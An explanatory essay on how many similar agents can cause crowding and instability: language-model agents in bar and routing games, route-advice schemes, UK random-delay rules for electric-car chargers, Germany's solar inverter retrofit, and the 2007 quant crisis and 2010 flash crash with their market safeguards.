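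Mori and Johnson tested language models in a version of the El Farol bar problem with four agents and room for two. Larger models overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin flips. The effect of size is uncertain because the agents' assigned personalities and the way they randomised also varied between runs. Personality clearly mattered, because with three agents and room for one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the bar 89% of the time and cautious ones 25%.

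*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports a similar experiment with seven agents running on very small models. When there was room for fewer than half of them, random choice with the right probability caused the fewest overloads. When there was room for more, a varied group of agents that learned from experience almost never caused an overload, partly because only three or four usually tried to get in, which left places empty. With room for five, random choice is set so that five agents try to get in on average, which overloads the system in about 36% of rounds.

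Language-model agents don't always act alike. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), all 40 agents chose the same road on the first day. After that, only some switched while others stuck with their habit, and travel times on the two roads evened out over the 20 days. Takata and colleagues let 20 GPT-4o agents walk around a simulated bar and talk to those nearby. Across ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above the crowding limit of 12. Identical models could act differently because of habit in the first experiment and separate memories and conversations in the second.

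### One provider, different advice

Agents that share a model usually act more alike, but a shared provider can also give them different instructions. If one company advises all 1,000 commuters, it can send exactly 600 through town and 400 around it. This avoids both the daily swings and the random scatter, and agents from unconnected companies would find it hard to achieve the same split.

Even a crude way of varying the information agents receive helps. When Ezaki and colleagues gave all 20 agents in a group yesterday's travel times, the trip took 71 minutes. When 5 of the 20 got the tip with the warning instead, the trip took 65 minutes, because the agents who avoided the emptier road offset the others' tendency to crowd onto it. When all 20 got the tip with the warning, the trip took 95 minutes.

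The theory behind such advice is *correlated equilibrium*. A coordinator draws a plan at random and tells each agent only its own part. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

Suppose two drivers each choose between a short road, which takes 20 minutes for one car but 60 if both use it, and a long road, which always takes 40. If they randomise independently, in equilibrium each takes the short road half the time, and the average trip takes 40 minutes. A coordinator can instead flip a coin to decide which driver takes which road. Both obey because switching would lengthen either driver's trip, from 40 minutes to 60 or from 20 to 40, and the average falls to 30 minutes.

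Route advice is less powerful with 1,000 commuters. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a proof that correlated equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria when each driver is too small to affect traffic. So if the commuters know how both roads work, the best advice they will all choose to obey gives a travel time of 34 minutes, not 32.

A provider can do better if it knows something that drivers don't. *Information design* means choosing who learns what, so that people who act in their own interest produce a better result. Suppose the bypass now always takes 30 minutes. The town road takes 10 + n/50 minutes for n drivers on clear days and 50 + n/50 during roadworks, which happen on half the days. If nobody knows which kind of day it is, everyone takes the bypass and needs 30 minutes. If the app tells everyone, all 1,000 drive through town on clear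 days, which also takes 30 minutes.

The app can instead pick 500 drivers at random on clear days and send only them through town, which takes them 20 minutes. It sends the other 500 to the bypass, and on days with roadworks it sends all 1,000 there. A driver sent to the bypass can work out that the day has only a one-in-three chance of being clear. Driving through town would take (20 + 50 + 50)/3 = 40 minutes on average, so the driver takes the bypass. The average trip falls to 27.5 minutes, and no trip takes more than 30.

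*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) gives conditions under which private advice of this kind can produce the best possible split of traffic between two roads. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (Wu and Amin, 2019) studies a related method that informs only some travellers, to keep traffic on one road below a chosen level.

The scheme depends on drivers not finding out about the roadworks elsewhere. An agent that checks a second app or a traffic camera would drive through town on every clear day. If every agent did this, the trip would take 30 minutes again. Agents can make these checks with far less effort than people can, so delegated agents may weaken the scheme even though they make it easier to send individual advice.

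### Would a user accept the slower road?

An agent that takes the town road with probability 0.6 serves its user well, since both roads take 34 minutes. A provider that aims for the 32-minute average acts against some users' interests, because it sends 600 people to a road that takes 10 minutes longer than the other one and 2 minutes longer than their trip would take without the scheme.

Taking turns would make this fairer. If everyone drives through town on two days out of five, each user averages 32 minutes and saves more than eight hours over 250 trips. I think a user could reasonably agree to that, and an agent that carried out the agreement would still be loyal. A provider that sent users the slow way without telling them would be much harder to defend.

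Agents that agree to take turns still have an incentive to cheat. One that always drives through town while all the others take turns gets its user there in 26 minutes. People may also be less willing to follow recommendations if they are treated unequally. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) cites earlier research that found unequal payoffs made such recommendations less effective.

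Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose one provider advises 900 of the commuters and a rival advises 100, and each minimises its own users' average time. The large provider does best by sending 340 users through town and 560 around it, while the rival sends all 100 through town. The large provider's users average 32.6 minutes and the rival's 27.6. Both averages are below 34 minutes, but users have a reason to switch to the rival, and the benefit shrinks as they switch.

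*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. In the paper's example, a provider with 90% of the clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly play one another. The smaller provider tells its clients to betray, and they lose 0.4 points on average, while the larger provider's clients lose 2.3. In a game that rewards siding with the majority, however, the larger provider's clients did better.

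People can also exploit agents that behave predictably. Ezaki and colleagues put 15 agents and 5 people in the same driving game, with the tip and the warning. The people learned to take the road the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. A commuter who let one of those agents choose the road would have traveled for almost twice as long as one who didn't.

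According to Madrigal, Bayen has proposed that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes, which would require rival companies to cooperate. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that today's services don't attempt this because they can't make drivers comply. An agent that drives the car would remove that obstacle, but rival companies would still have an incentive to send their own users by the faster route.

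A toll would avoid the conflict. If the town road had a toll that drivers valued at 10 minutes of their time, the two roads would be equally attractive with 400 drivers in town and 600 on the bypass. An agent could then serve only its own user and still help produce the best split. But few drivers would feel better off after paying the toll unless they got the money back in some way.

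## Electric-car chargers and the legal duty to delay at random

A power grid can fail within seconds, so the British government acted before electric-car chargers had caused a surge. Since June 2022, most new home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain have had to wait a random time before they start, which requires only a clock and a simple rule, not AI.

### Why a sudden step is dangerous

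Many electricity suppliers sell cheaper power at night. If the price falls at midnight, every charger on that tariff that is set to save money starts at midnight. A company that controls chargers remotely can also start them all at once with one message. When a power cut ends, every charger with a car attached resumes at the same time.

A typical home charger draws 7 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them add 700 megawatts, about as much as a large generating unit produces. The grid must match generation to consumption from one second to the next. When generation falls short, the missing energy comes out of the rotation of the generators. They slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz. At first it falls at this rate:

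Hertz per second = 50 × P/(2E)

Here P is the sudden extra load and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. If E is 120 gigawatt-seconds, a step of 0.7 gigawatts makes the frequency fall at about 0.15 hertz per second. Britain's grid operator normally keeps the frequency within 0.2 hertz of 50. Without help from reserves, the frequency would leave that range in less than a second and a half. If it falls much further, automatic switches cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

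If the same chargers start at random times spread evenly over 600 seconds, demand rises by only about 1.2 megawatts a second, and power stations have ten minutes to raise their output. The rise is also smooth, because the number of chargers starting each second averages about 167, with a standard deviation of 13.

Britain keeps reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, so 700 megawatts alone would probably not cause a blackout. But the number of electric cars is growing, and a committee of the UK Parliament has heard that more than 1.8 million battery electric vehicles are on the road. If they all started charging at 7 kilowatts at once, demand would jump by 12,600 megawatts. They would never all be plugged in on one night, but even a fifth of them would add about 2,500 megawatts.

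### What the 2021 regulations require

The UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a random delay before charging starts or its rate changes. By default the delay lasts up to 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new one each time, to the nearest second. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely.

The owner can cancel the delay each time, unless that would endanger someone. The delay also doesn't apply if the charger has already had an equivalent delay, or if an outside company is directly controlling it to benefit the grid.

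The regulations cover car and van chargers that businesses sell for use in England, Scotland and Wales. They exempt public chargers, rapid chargers of 50 kilowatts or more, and charging cables that can't send or receive information. Chargers sold before 30 June 2022 are also exempt, so these may still start charging exactly at midnight.

The text sets a maximum delay but doesn't require all delays up to that maximum to be equally likely. If most chargers had delays of under ten seconds, the step in demand would be almost as steep as before. The chargers also need separate random numbers, because a program that calculated the delay from the time of day alone would give them all the same delay.

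A separate rule requires new chargers to come with default charging hours outside the peak, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 AM and 4 to 10 PM on weekdays. Owners can accept, change or remove these hours when they first use the charger, and can change their choice later. A charger sold with an agreement to adjust its charging for the grid's benefit doesn't need the default hours.

Random delay suits chargers much better than ticket sales because drivers gain little from going first. A car that needs three hours of charging during a seven-hour cheap period will be ready by morning whether it starts at midnight or ten minutes later. Drivers who have to leave in half an hour can cancel the delay, and they are unlikely to all plug in at the same second.

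### The objections

Before making the rules, the government consulted industry and the public. Its summary of the *Electric vehicle smart charging consultation* reports that 43 respondents supported a random delay and 23 opposed it. Seven opponents expected customers to dislike waiting, and one thought people would assume the charger was broken. Eight respondents called the proposal arbitrary or short of evidence. Others said charger operators could stagger the chargers without a law, or suggested a "soft start", with each charger raising its power gradually over about ten minutes.

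A soft start would raise demand about as gradually as random delays, without making anyone wait for charging to begin. But it would need chargers and cars that work well at low power, and some respondents warned that charging at low power is inefficient.

*Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021) gives the Department for Transport's reasons for requiring random delays. The department said that Britain's smart electricity meters already used them successfully and that staggering would be essential as the number of chargers grew, including after power cuts. In response to complaints about waiting, it let users cancel the delay and set the default maximum at 10 minutes instead of 30. It expected that it might have to lengthen the default as more people bought electric cars. If 1.8 million chargers were due to start together, demand would rise by 21 megawatts a second with delays of up to 10 minutes,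 and by 7 megawatts a second with delays of up to 30 minutes.

The government changed the policy because twenty-six respondents warned that if the law named a cheap or off-peak charging period, demand would peak again when that period began. It instead defined the hours to avoid and let manufacturers choose when charging should begin, hoping they would choose different times. This probably spreads demand less than it could, because 10 PM is an obvious choice for every manufacturer, and a popular tariff can cause its customers' chargers to start together when its price falls.

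### How the rule has worked so far

The first official study of the regulations, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024), covered how companies and customers responded. By early 2023, manufacturers reported that more than 90% of the models on sale had the required features, apart from security features, which became compulsory later. Drivers knew little about smart charging and were more likely to ignore its features than to override them. This helps a default delay, which works as long as the owner does nothing. The study's interview samples were small and non-random, and it didn't measure any effect on the grid. The department planned an interim evaluation of the effects by 2025 and a final one by 2027.

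In a December 2025 consultation on its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, the government reported that some companies had read the right to cancel the delay as allowing a permanent off switch. A driver who used the switch once, perhaps when in a hurry, would then have no random delay for years.

The government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would close this gap by restoring the delay the next time the charger is used. They would also extend random delays to home batteries and several kinds of electric heating, including most heat pumps, from 31 December 2027. But nothing in the draft clearly stops an AI agent from cancelling the delay every night on its user's behalf. The company behind such an agent might count as a "load controller", a party other than the user that sends control signals to appliances. The government plans to license load controllers.

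Restarting after a power cut needs a separate rule, because the driver may have cancelled the random delay for the charging session that was interrupted. The government proposes that appliances apply a random delay when a load resumes by itself, but not when a person switches it on. The rule would begin as voluntary guidance and become law from about 2029.

BEAMA (2026), a trade body for makers of electrical equipment, said the draft could not be implemented in its current form. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, asked the government to consider people who need predictable warmth, and called for clear information about how delays and overrides work.

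### When one company controls many chargers

Chargers under outside control are exempt because the grid sometimes needs them to act together. If a power station fails and 100,000 cars stop charging within a second, demand falls by 700 megawatts just when the grid is short of power. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, most of that reduction would come too late to help.

But the same arrangement lets one company's mistake switch thousands of chargers on or off at once. The charger maker myenergi says in *Smart charge point regulations explained* that it enrols its devices in a service run by its partner Axle Energy, and that chargers providing such a service skip the delay. The government expects smart car charging to provide about 4.5 gigawatts of flexibility by 2030, according to BEAMA's *ZEV Mandate changes could delay £1.56 billion in UK EV home charging* (2026). If one company controlled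 a third of that, a faulty message, or an attacker who broke into its systems, could add or remove 1.5 gigawatts within seconds.

The Department for Transport acknowledged in 2021 that rules for devices could not fully deal with these risks. The government has since proposed a licence for organisations that control household appliances, which would require them to manage random delays without endangering the grid's stability. This would put the duty on the organisation that can see the whole fleet and give its chargers different starting times.

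### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Germany discovered a similar danger after the solar equipment was already on people's roofs. Solar installations use an inverter to convert the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid. German technical rules from the mid-2000s required inverters on local networks to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. A high frequency means the grid has too much power, so it was reasonable for a few small installations to switch off.

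By 2011, an estimated 9 gigawatts or so of solar power could have shut off at that threshold on a sunny day, while the fast reserves for all of continental Europe were 3 gigawatts. The inverters would have shut off together because they shared a trigger, rather than a starting time. A modest surplus of power could then have instantly become a huge shortage, and the frequency would have plunged.

A German ordinance of July 2012 required changes to about 315,000 installations larger than 10 kilowatts. The estimated cost ranged from about €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per installation, and electricity customers paid it through network charges and the renewable-energy surcharge. Many modified inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Those that couldn't do this were given different cut-off frequencies so that they would no longer all disconnect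 together.

A grid with too much power needs some inverters to respond immediately, so a random delay of ten minutes would have been a poor solution here. Different thresholds make the response proportionate, because more installations switch off as the frequency rises further. Acting early is also cheaper. Adding a random delay to a new charger's software costs very little, whereas Germany had to send technicians to hundreds of thousands of buildings.

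### Why ten minutes doesn't flatten the night

A short delay makes the load rise more slowly but doesn't lower the peak. Suppose 100,000 cars each need 21 kilowatt-hours, which takes three hours at 7 kilowatts, and electricity is cheap from midnight to 7 AM. Spread evenly over those seven hours, the charging would draw a constant 300 megawatts. The table compares this with the load under several simple rules.

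| When the cars start | How fast the load rises | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| All at midnight | 700 megawatts at once | 700 megawatts |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 1.2 megawatts a second | 700 megawatts |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | 0.4 megawatts a second | 700 megawatts |
| Random start between midnight and 4 AM | 0.05 megawatts a second | 525 megawatts |
| Half on a tariff that is cheap from midnight, half on one that is cheap from 3:30 AM, each with a 10-minute delay | 0.6 megawatts a second | 350 megawatts |

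Engineers call a new peak of this kind a *rebound peak*, because it appears when people move their demand away from the old one. If the same drivers ignored prices and plugged in when they got home, at times spread evenly between 5 and 9 PM, their cars would draw at most 525 megawatts. The cheap tariff raises that maximum to 700. The whole grid may still benefit, since other demand is much lower at night, but a local transformer may not. If it has 200 kilowatts to spare and 50 cars on the street charge together, they need 350. A ten-minute delay doesn't reduce that load during the three hours of charging that follow.

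Smarter software can make rebound peaks worse. A home agent that minimises its user's bill looks for the cheapest hours, and if every agent receives the same prices, they all find the same hours. *Residential Demand Response* (Muratori and Rizzoni, 2016) simulated large numbers of homes whose systems scheduled appliances and electric cars at the lowest cost. In the simulations, simple time-of-day prices could create pronounced rebound peaks once many homes had such systems. The paper proposed giving different groups of homes different price schedules, as in the last row of the table.

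Giving customers different tariffs reduces the peak without requiring any agent to act against its user. This stops working if customers can switch freely and one tariff is plainly better, because agents that look for savings will move their users onto it. A supplier would have to keep the tariffs about equally attractive, or rotate them so that nobody always gets the less convenient hours.

Agents can also spread out their demand under a single price if that price responds to demand and they don't all react fully at once. In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), Ramchurn and colleagues simulated home agents that gradually shifted when they ran appliances in response to the grid's prices. With average consumption patterns for 26 million British homes, this cut peak household demand by up to 17%. The result depends on all the agents adapting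 in the way the designers chose. If a million agents each moved their whole load to the previous day's cheapest hour, the peak would move to a different hour each night.

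## Trading algorithms in August 2007 and on 6 May 2010

Every sale in a stock market lowers the price a little, whereas car chargers that all start at midnight don't change the night tariff, because the supplier fixed it in advance. Other traders react to the lower share price. Some buy because the share now looks cheap, which steadies the market. Others sell because they trade with borrowed money and have to limit their losses, or because they set a program to sell if the price fell that far. In August 2007 and on 6 May 2010, well before language-model agents existed, this kind of selling overwhelmed the buyers.

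### Why a sale moves the price

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose buyers have offered to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00, 1,000 at $19.90 and 1,000 at $19.80. Someone who sells them 500 shares gets $20.00 for each. Someone who instead sells 1,500 gets $20.00 for the first 1,000 and $19.90 for the last 500. If buyers first cancel offers for 500 shares at each price, selling 1,500 shares pushes the price down to $19.80.

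Price impact therefore depends on the buyers as much as on the sellers. A sudden fall can mean that many people are selling, that few are waiting to buy, or both, and the price alone doesn't show which. Prices that fall for lack of buyers tend to recover once buyers arrive, while prices that fall on bad news about a company usually stay down, so whether the price recovers is a clue to the cause.

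### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost large sums. They were "quant" funds, which use computer models to choose shares. Most were also *market-neutral*, meaning they bought shares that their models rated highly and *shorted* an equal value of shares rated poorly. Shorting means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Such a fund's profit or loss should depend on the difference in returns between the two groups, whatever the market as a whole does.

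In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed the "unwind hypothesis", that one or more large quant funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments elsewhere in the same firm. To close its positions, such a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it shorted. This pushes the first group down and the second up, so other funds with similar holdings lose on both. The average of all shares hardly changes, which is why the main market indexes made no unusual moves on 7 and 8 August while the quant funds were losing heavily.

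Borrowing turned these losses into further sales. A fund with $100 million of its own capital might own $400 million of shares and have shorted another $400 million, which gives it a leverage of 8 to 1. If the shares it owns fall by 1% and the ones it shorted rise by 1%, it loses $8 million. To get back to 8 to 1 with $92 million of capital, it has to sell $28 million of the shares it owns and buy back $36 million of the shorted shares. This $64 million of trading pushes prices further in the direction that caused the loss.

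If the trading forced by a 1% move shifts prices by another g%, the next round shifts them by g²%, and so on. The total move is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) percent

Suppose $640 million of such trading moves prices by 1%. If one fund acts alone, g is 0.1 and the original 1% move grows only to 1.1%. With five funds that hold the same shares, g is 0.5 and the move doubles to 2%. With nine funds it reaches 10%, and with ten or more it keeps growing until new buyers step in or the funds run out of assets to sell. This can happen whenever the funds own the same shares and have borrowed heavily, even if they don't make the same decision on the same morning.

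### What was observed and what was inferred

Khandani and Lo could not see any fund's positions, so they used a simple trading strategy to detect when funds were selling. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better, with larger positions in the shares that moved furthest. It makes money when the previous day's moves reverse and loses money when the same shares keep falling, as happens when a large owner sells them in stages.

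Applied to actual share prices, this strategy would have lost 1.16% on 7 August, 2.83% on 8 August and 2.86% on 9 August. Its typical daily swing in 2006 was about half a percent. On 10 August it would have gained 5.92%, leaving a loss of only 0.43% for the whole week. The quick reversal is good evidence that the losses came from a shortage of buyers rather than bad news about the companies.

Real funds did much worse than the strategy because of leverage. With 8 to 1 leverage, $100 invested in the strategy on the evening of 6 August would have shrunk to about $75 in three days and recovered to about $93 on the fourth. A fund that had halved its leverage before the rebound would have ended with about $84. Many funds cut their positions during those days and missed part of the recovery. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) quotes press reports that one Goldman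 Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

The second paper, subtitled *Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, examined hundreds of millions of individual trades. It ranked shares by five measures that quant funds commonly use, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. From late July, shares at the extremes of these rankings traded unusually often, as they would if funds using such measures were closing their positions. The trades pointed to a brief wave of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 PM.

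Price impact had also been growing. By 26 July, Khandani and Lo's measure of it was about one and a half times its level on 2 July. They calculate that by then a $5,000 trade moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had earlier in the month. That comparison depends heavily on their formula, in which impact grows with the logarithm of a trade's size, so the increase of about half is more reliable.

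Khandani and Lo also tested a faster strategy that, every five minutes, buys whatever has just fallen and sells whatever has just risen. This resembles what a *market maker* does, a trader who is always ready to buy and sell and earns the small difference between the two prices. On 8 August the strategy lost an average of 0.19% on positions held for five minutes and 0.62% on those held for an hour. In July, its five-minute result had typically varied by less than 0.02%. They conclude that market makers, some of them hedge funds with no duty to keep trading, probably began to pull out on 8 August. This is the weaker part of their case, because heavier selling to the same number of buyers would cause similar losses.

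The prices, trading volumes and reported fund losses are observed, but the initial forced sale, the reason for it and the departure of market makers are inferred. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative in both papers. In the first, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by the second, they doubted that even those directly involved understood all of it.

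They did find that increased borrowing could plausibly explain why the funds had become so fragile. The detector strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into trading on the same small price differences. Funds borrowed more to keep their investors' returns up. During a similar hedge fund crisis in the bond market in August 1998, the same strategy showed no sign of trouble.

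### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much faster than the August 2007 episode and affected the whole US stock market. It began in the E-mini, a *futures contract* whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders use it to bet on the market as a whole or to protect against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000.

The staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of the trading records. The table combines the two accounts and uses New York time.

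| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 PM | On a day that is already nervous, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:42 | High-frequency traders, among others, absorb the first sales and build up about 3,000 contracts |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings change by only about 200 |
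| 2:45:28 | The E-mini is down 5.1% since 2:32, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

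Each minute, the selling program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an ordinary market, this is a sensible way to avoid overwhelming buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

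Volume per minute during the 36 minutes was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, but by 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. The program seems to have treated the high volume as a sign of liquidity even though liquidity had fallen.

By the end, almost any sale moved the price. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, told the US Senate that the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in the last half-second before the pause. That drop came on sales of just 1,100 contracts, worth less than $60 million.

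The fall spread to ordinary shares because some traders bought E-minis cheaply and sold the matching shares in New York. Falling prices there triggered *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell once a share drops to a chosen level. Some of these orders could be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices as low as a penny at which nobody expects to trade. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

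### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classed 16 of the 15,422 accounts active that day as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded very large numbers of contracts but together rarely held more than about 4,000, about a twentieth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell.

The 16 high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. They bought a little at first, then sold when they reached the limit of what they were willing to hold. The buyers were often other high-frequency traders in the same position, so the contracts passed repeatedly among them. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

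On ordinary days, when few offers remain at the current price, these traders take the last ones and move to the next price before slower traders can react, which makes trouble more likely. On the three previous days, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of those that took the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Slower market makers tend to lose on these moves, and Kirilenko and colleagues argue that they hold fewer contracts as a result. The researchers could not measure this effect directly because the CFTC had closed its data to outside academics.

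### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, rejected the idea that one customer's order had crashed the market. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the customer made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The customer sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

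The order's share of total volume understates its size, because most of the volume that afternoon came from traders who bought and sold again within seconds or minutes. The market had to absorb the net selling by people who wanted to end the day with fewer contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues call them fundamental sellers and put their net sales during the price fall at 83,599 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, or roughly 40% of those net sales.

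The exchange's point about the recovery is much stronger, and the trading records support it.

| Net trading in E-mini contracts | During the fall (13 minutes) | During the recovery (23 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by fundamental sellers | 83,599 | 110,177 |
| Bought by fundamental buyers | 49,665 | 110,369 |
| Bought by opportunistic traders, who switch between strategies | 31,446 | 3,909 |

Selling per minute was only about a fifth lower while the price recovered than while it fell, and buying by fundamental buyers was about a third higher. A large sale can evidently go through in a rising market if there are enough buyers.

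Another suspect entered the dispute in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anybody accepts them. A large number of fake sell orders can persuade other traders that the price is about to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted to manipulating the E-mini market between 2009 and 2014 with an automated program, among other methods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In January 2020 he was sentenced to a year of home detention.

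Sarao's plea doesn't settle what caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports only that his fake trades "may have contributed". He used these methods for about five years, but the market crashed like this on only one afternoon, so the methods can't have been enough alone. The fake trades may have scared off some buyers on a day when few were left. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash, though as an exchange it has an interest in saying so.

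### Too much sameness or too few buyers

In August 2007, the losses fell almost entirely on funds with similar holdings, and they began before market makers apparently withdrew on 8 August. A lack of buyers then probably made the worst two days worse.

On 6 May 2010, the lack of buyers mattered more than correlated selling. The mutual fund company acted independently, and no crowd of identical programs sold alongside it. The accounts that behaved alike were on the buying side. Sixteen accounts that handled nearly a third of the market's volume all refused to hold more than a small number of contracts, and all tried to get rid of them within minutes. Later, thousands of stop-loss orders followed the same fixed rule.

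Delegated agents could produce either pattern. If their users have borrowed money to buy similar investments, one user's forced sale can cause losses for the others, even when every agent runs on a different model. If many agents have the same instruction to stop trading when prices swing, buyers will disappear at the same time even if no agent sells.

### Trading halts

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading, which gives buyers time to arrive. The most encouraging example is the five-second pause on 6 May, which the exchange's software triggered because the next trades would have moved the price too far. The E-mini reopened three ticks (its smallest price steps) higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. CME Group noted that the stock market, which had no such pause, continued to fall after the futures had stopped. This is one case, described by the company that designed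 the pause, and prices might have turned anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues still recommend short pauses that end with an auction, so that buyers don't have to race one another back into the market.

US regulators brought in a broader version for individual shares in 2013, called Limit Up-Limit Down. The system sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside it. For most large companies the band is 5% either way. If the best offer to sell sits at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds and nobody takes it, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

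If the average price is $100, the lowest permitted price is $95, so a stop-loss order can no longer sell a sound company's shares for a penny. But the band moves down with the price. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below the five-minute average, and trading is not halted. The share would have to fall by roughly 2% a minute to reach the limit. The losses of August 2007 built up over days across hundreds of shares, so the rule would have done very little to prevent them.

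The rule's first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. The rule caused nearly 1,300 trading halts that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Traders can work out a fund's value only when the shares in it are trading. Halts and late openings forced them to guess, and some market makers stayed away. Regulators and exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen. Researchers have tried the rule in simulated markets where the traders are language models.

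US exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of October 1987, when automated "portfolio insurance" added to the selling. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 during the day stops all trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

The usual objection is that a halt draws the price towards the level that triggers it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Someone who needs cash by this evening, and sees the market down 6% with a halt due at 7%, has good reason to sell now rather than risk being locked in. Each such sale brings the halt closer and gives the next person more reason to hurry, so the rule can cause the kind of run it was meant to stop.

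The best-known example is China in January 2016. On 4 January, the first day of a market-wide circuit breaker, the main index of large companies fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of the restart, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened before 10 AM, after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

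China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second one shut the market for the day. Anybody who still held shares after the first halt knew they might have only minutes left to sell. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and their halts are short. The S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13% threshold. China's design probably made the first week worse, but investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, and Shanghai's main index dropped by more than 5% again on 11 January, when the circuit breaker was gone.

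Delegated agents might strengthen the magnet effect. Many human investors don't know where the thresholds are, but every agent can look them up, calculate how close the market is and sell when it has fallen 6.5%.

### Auctions many times a second

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so being a thousandth of a second faster can be very profitable. In 2010 a company finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for messages from 16 milliseconds to 13.

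The race makes markets less liquid. Suppose the E-mini drops in Chicago while a market maker in New York is still offering to pay the old price for a fund that tracks the same index. The market maker tries to cancel its offer before any of ten fast traders can sell to it at that price. If all eleven are equally fast, it succeeds one time in eleven. To cover the losses, it offers worse prices or smaller quantities to everyone.

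Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the typical arbitrage opportunity between the E-mini and the matching fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster equipment changed who earned the profit on each opportunity, but the amount stayed about the same.

They suggest *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then finds the one price at which the amounts people want to buy and sell match. All trades happen at that price. As in the lottery for appointments, it makes no difference who sent an order first within the interval. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the market maker gains from that speed only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the 100-millisecond interval. Even then, several fast traders want to sell at the old price, so they have to undercut one another.

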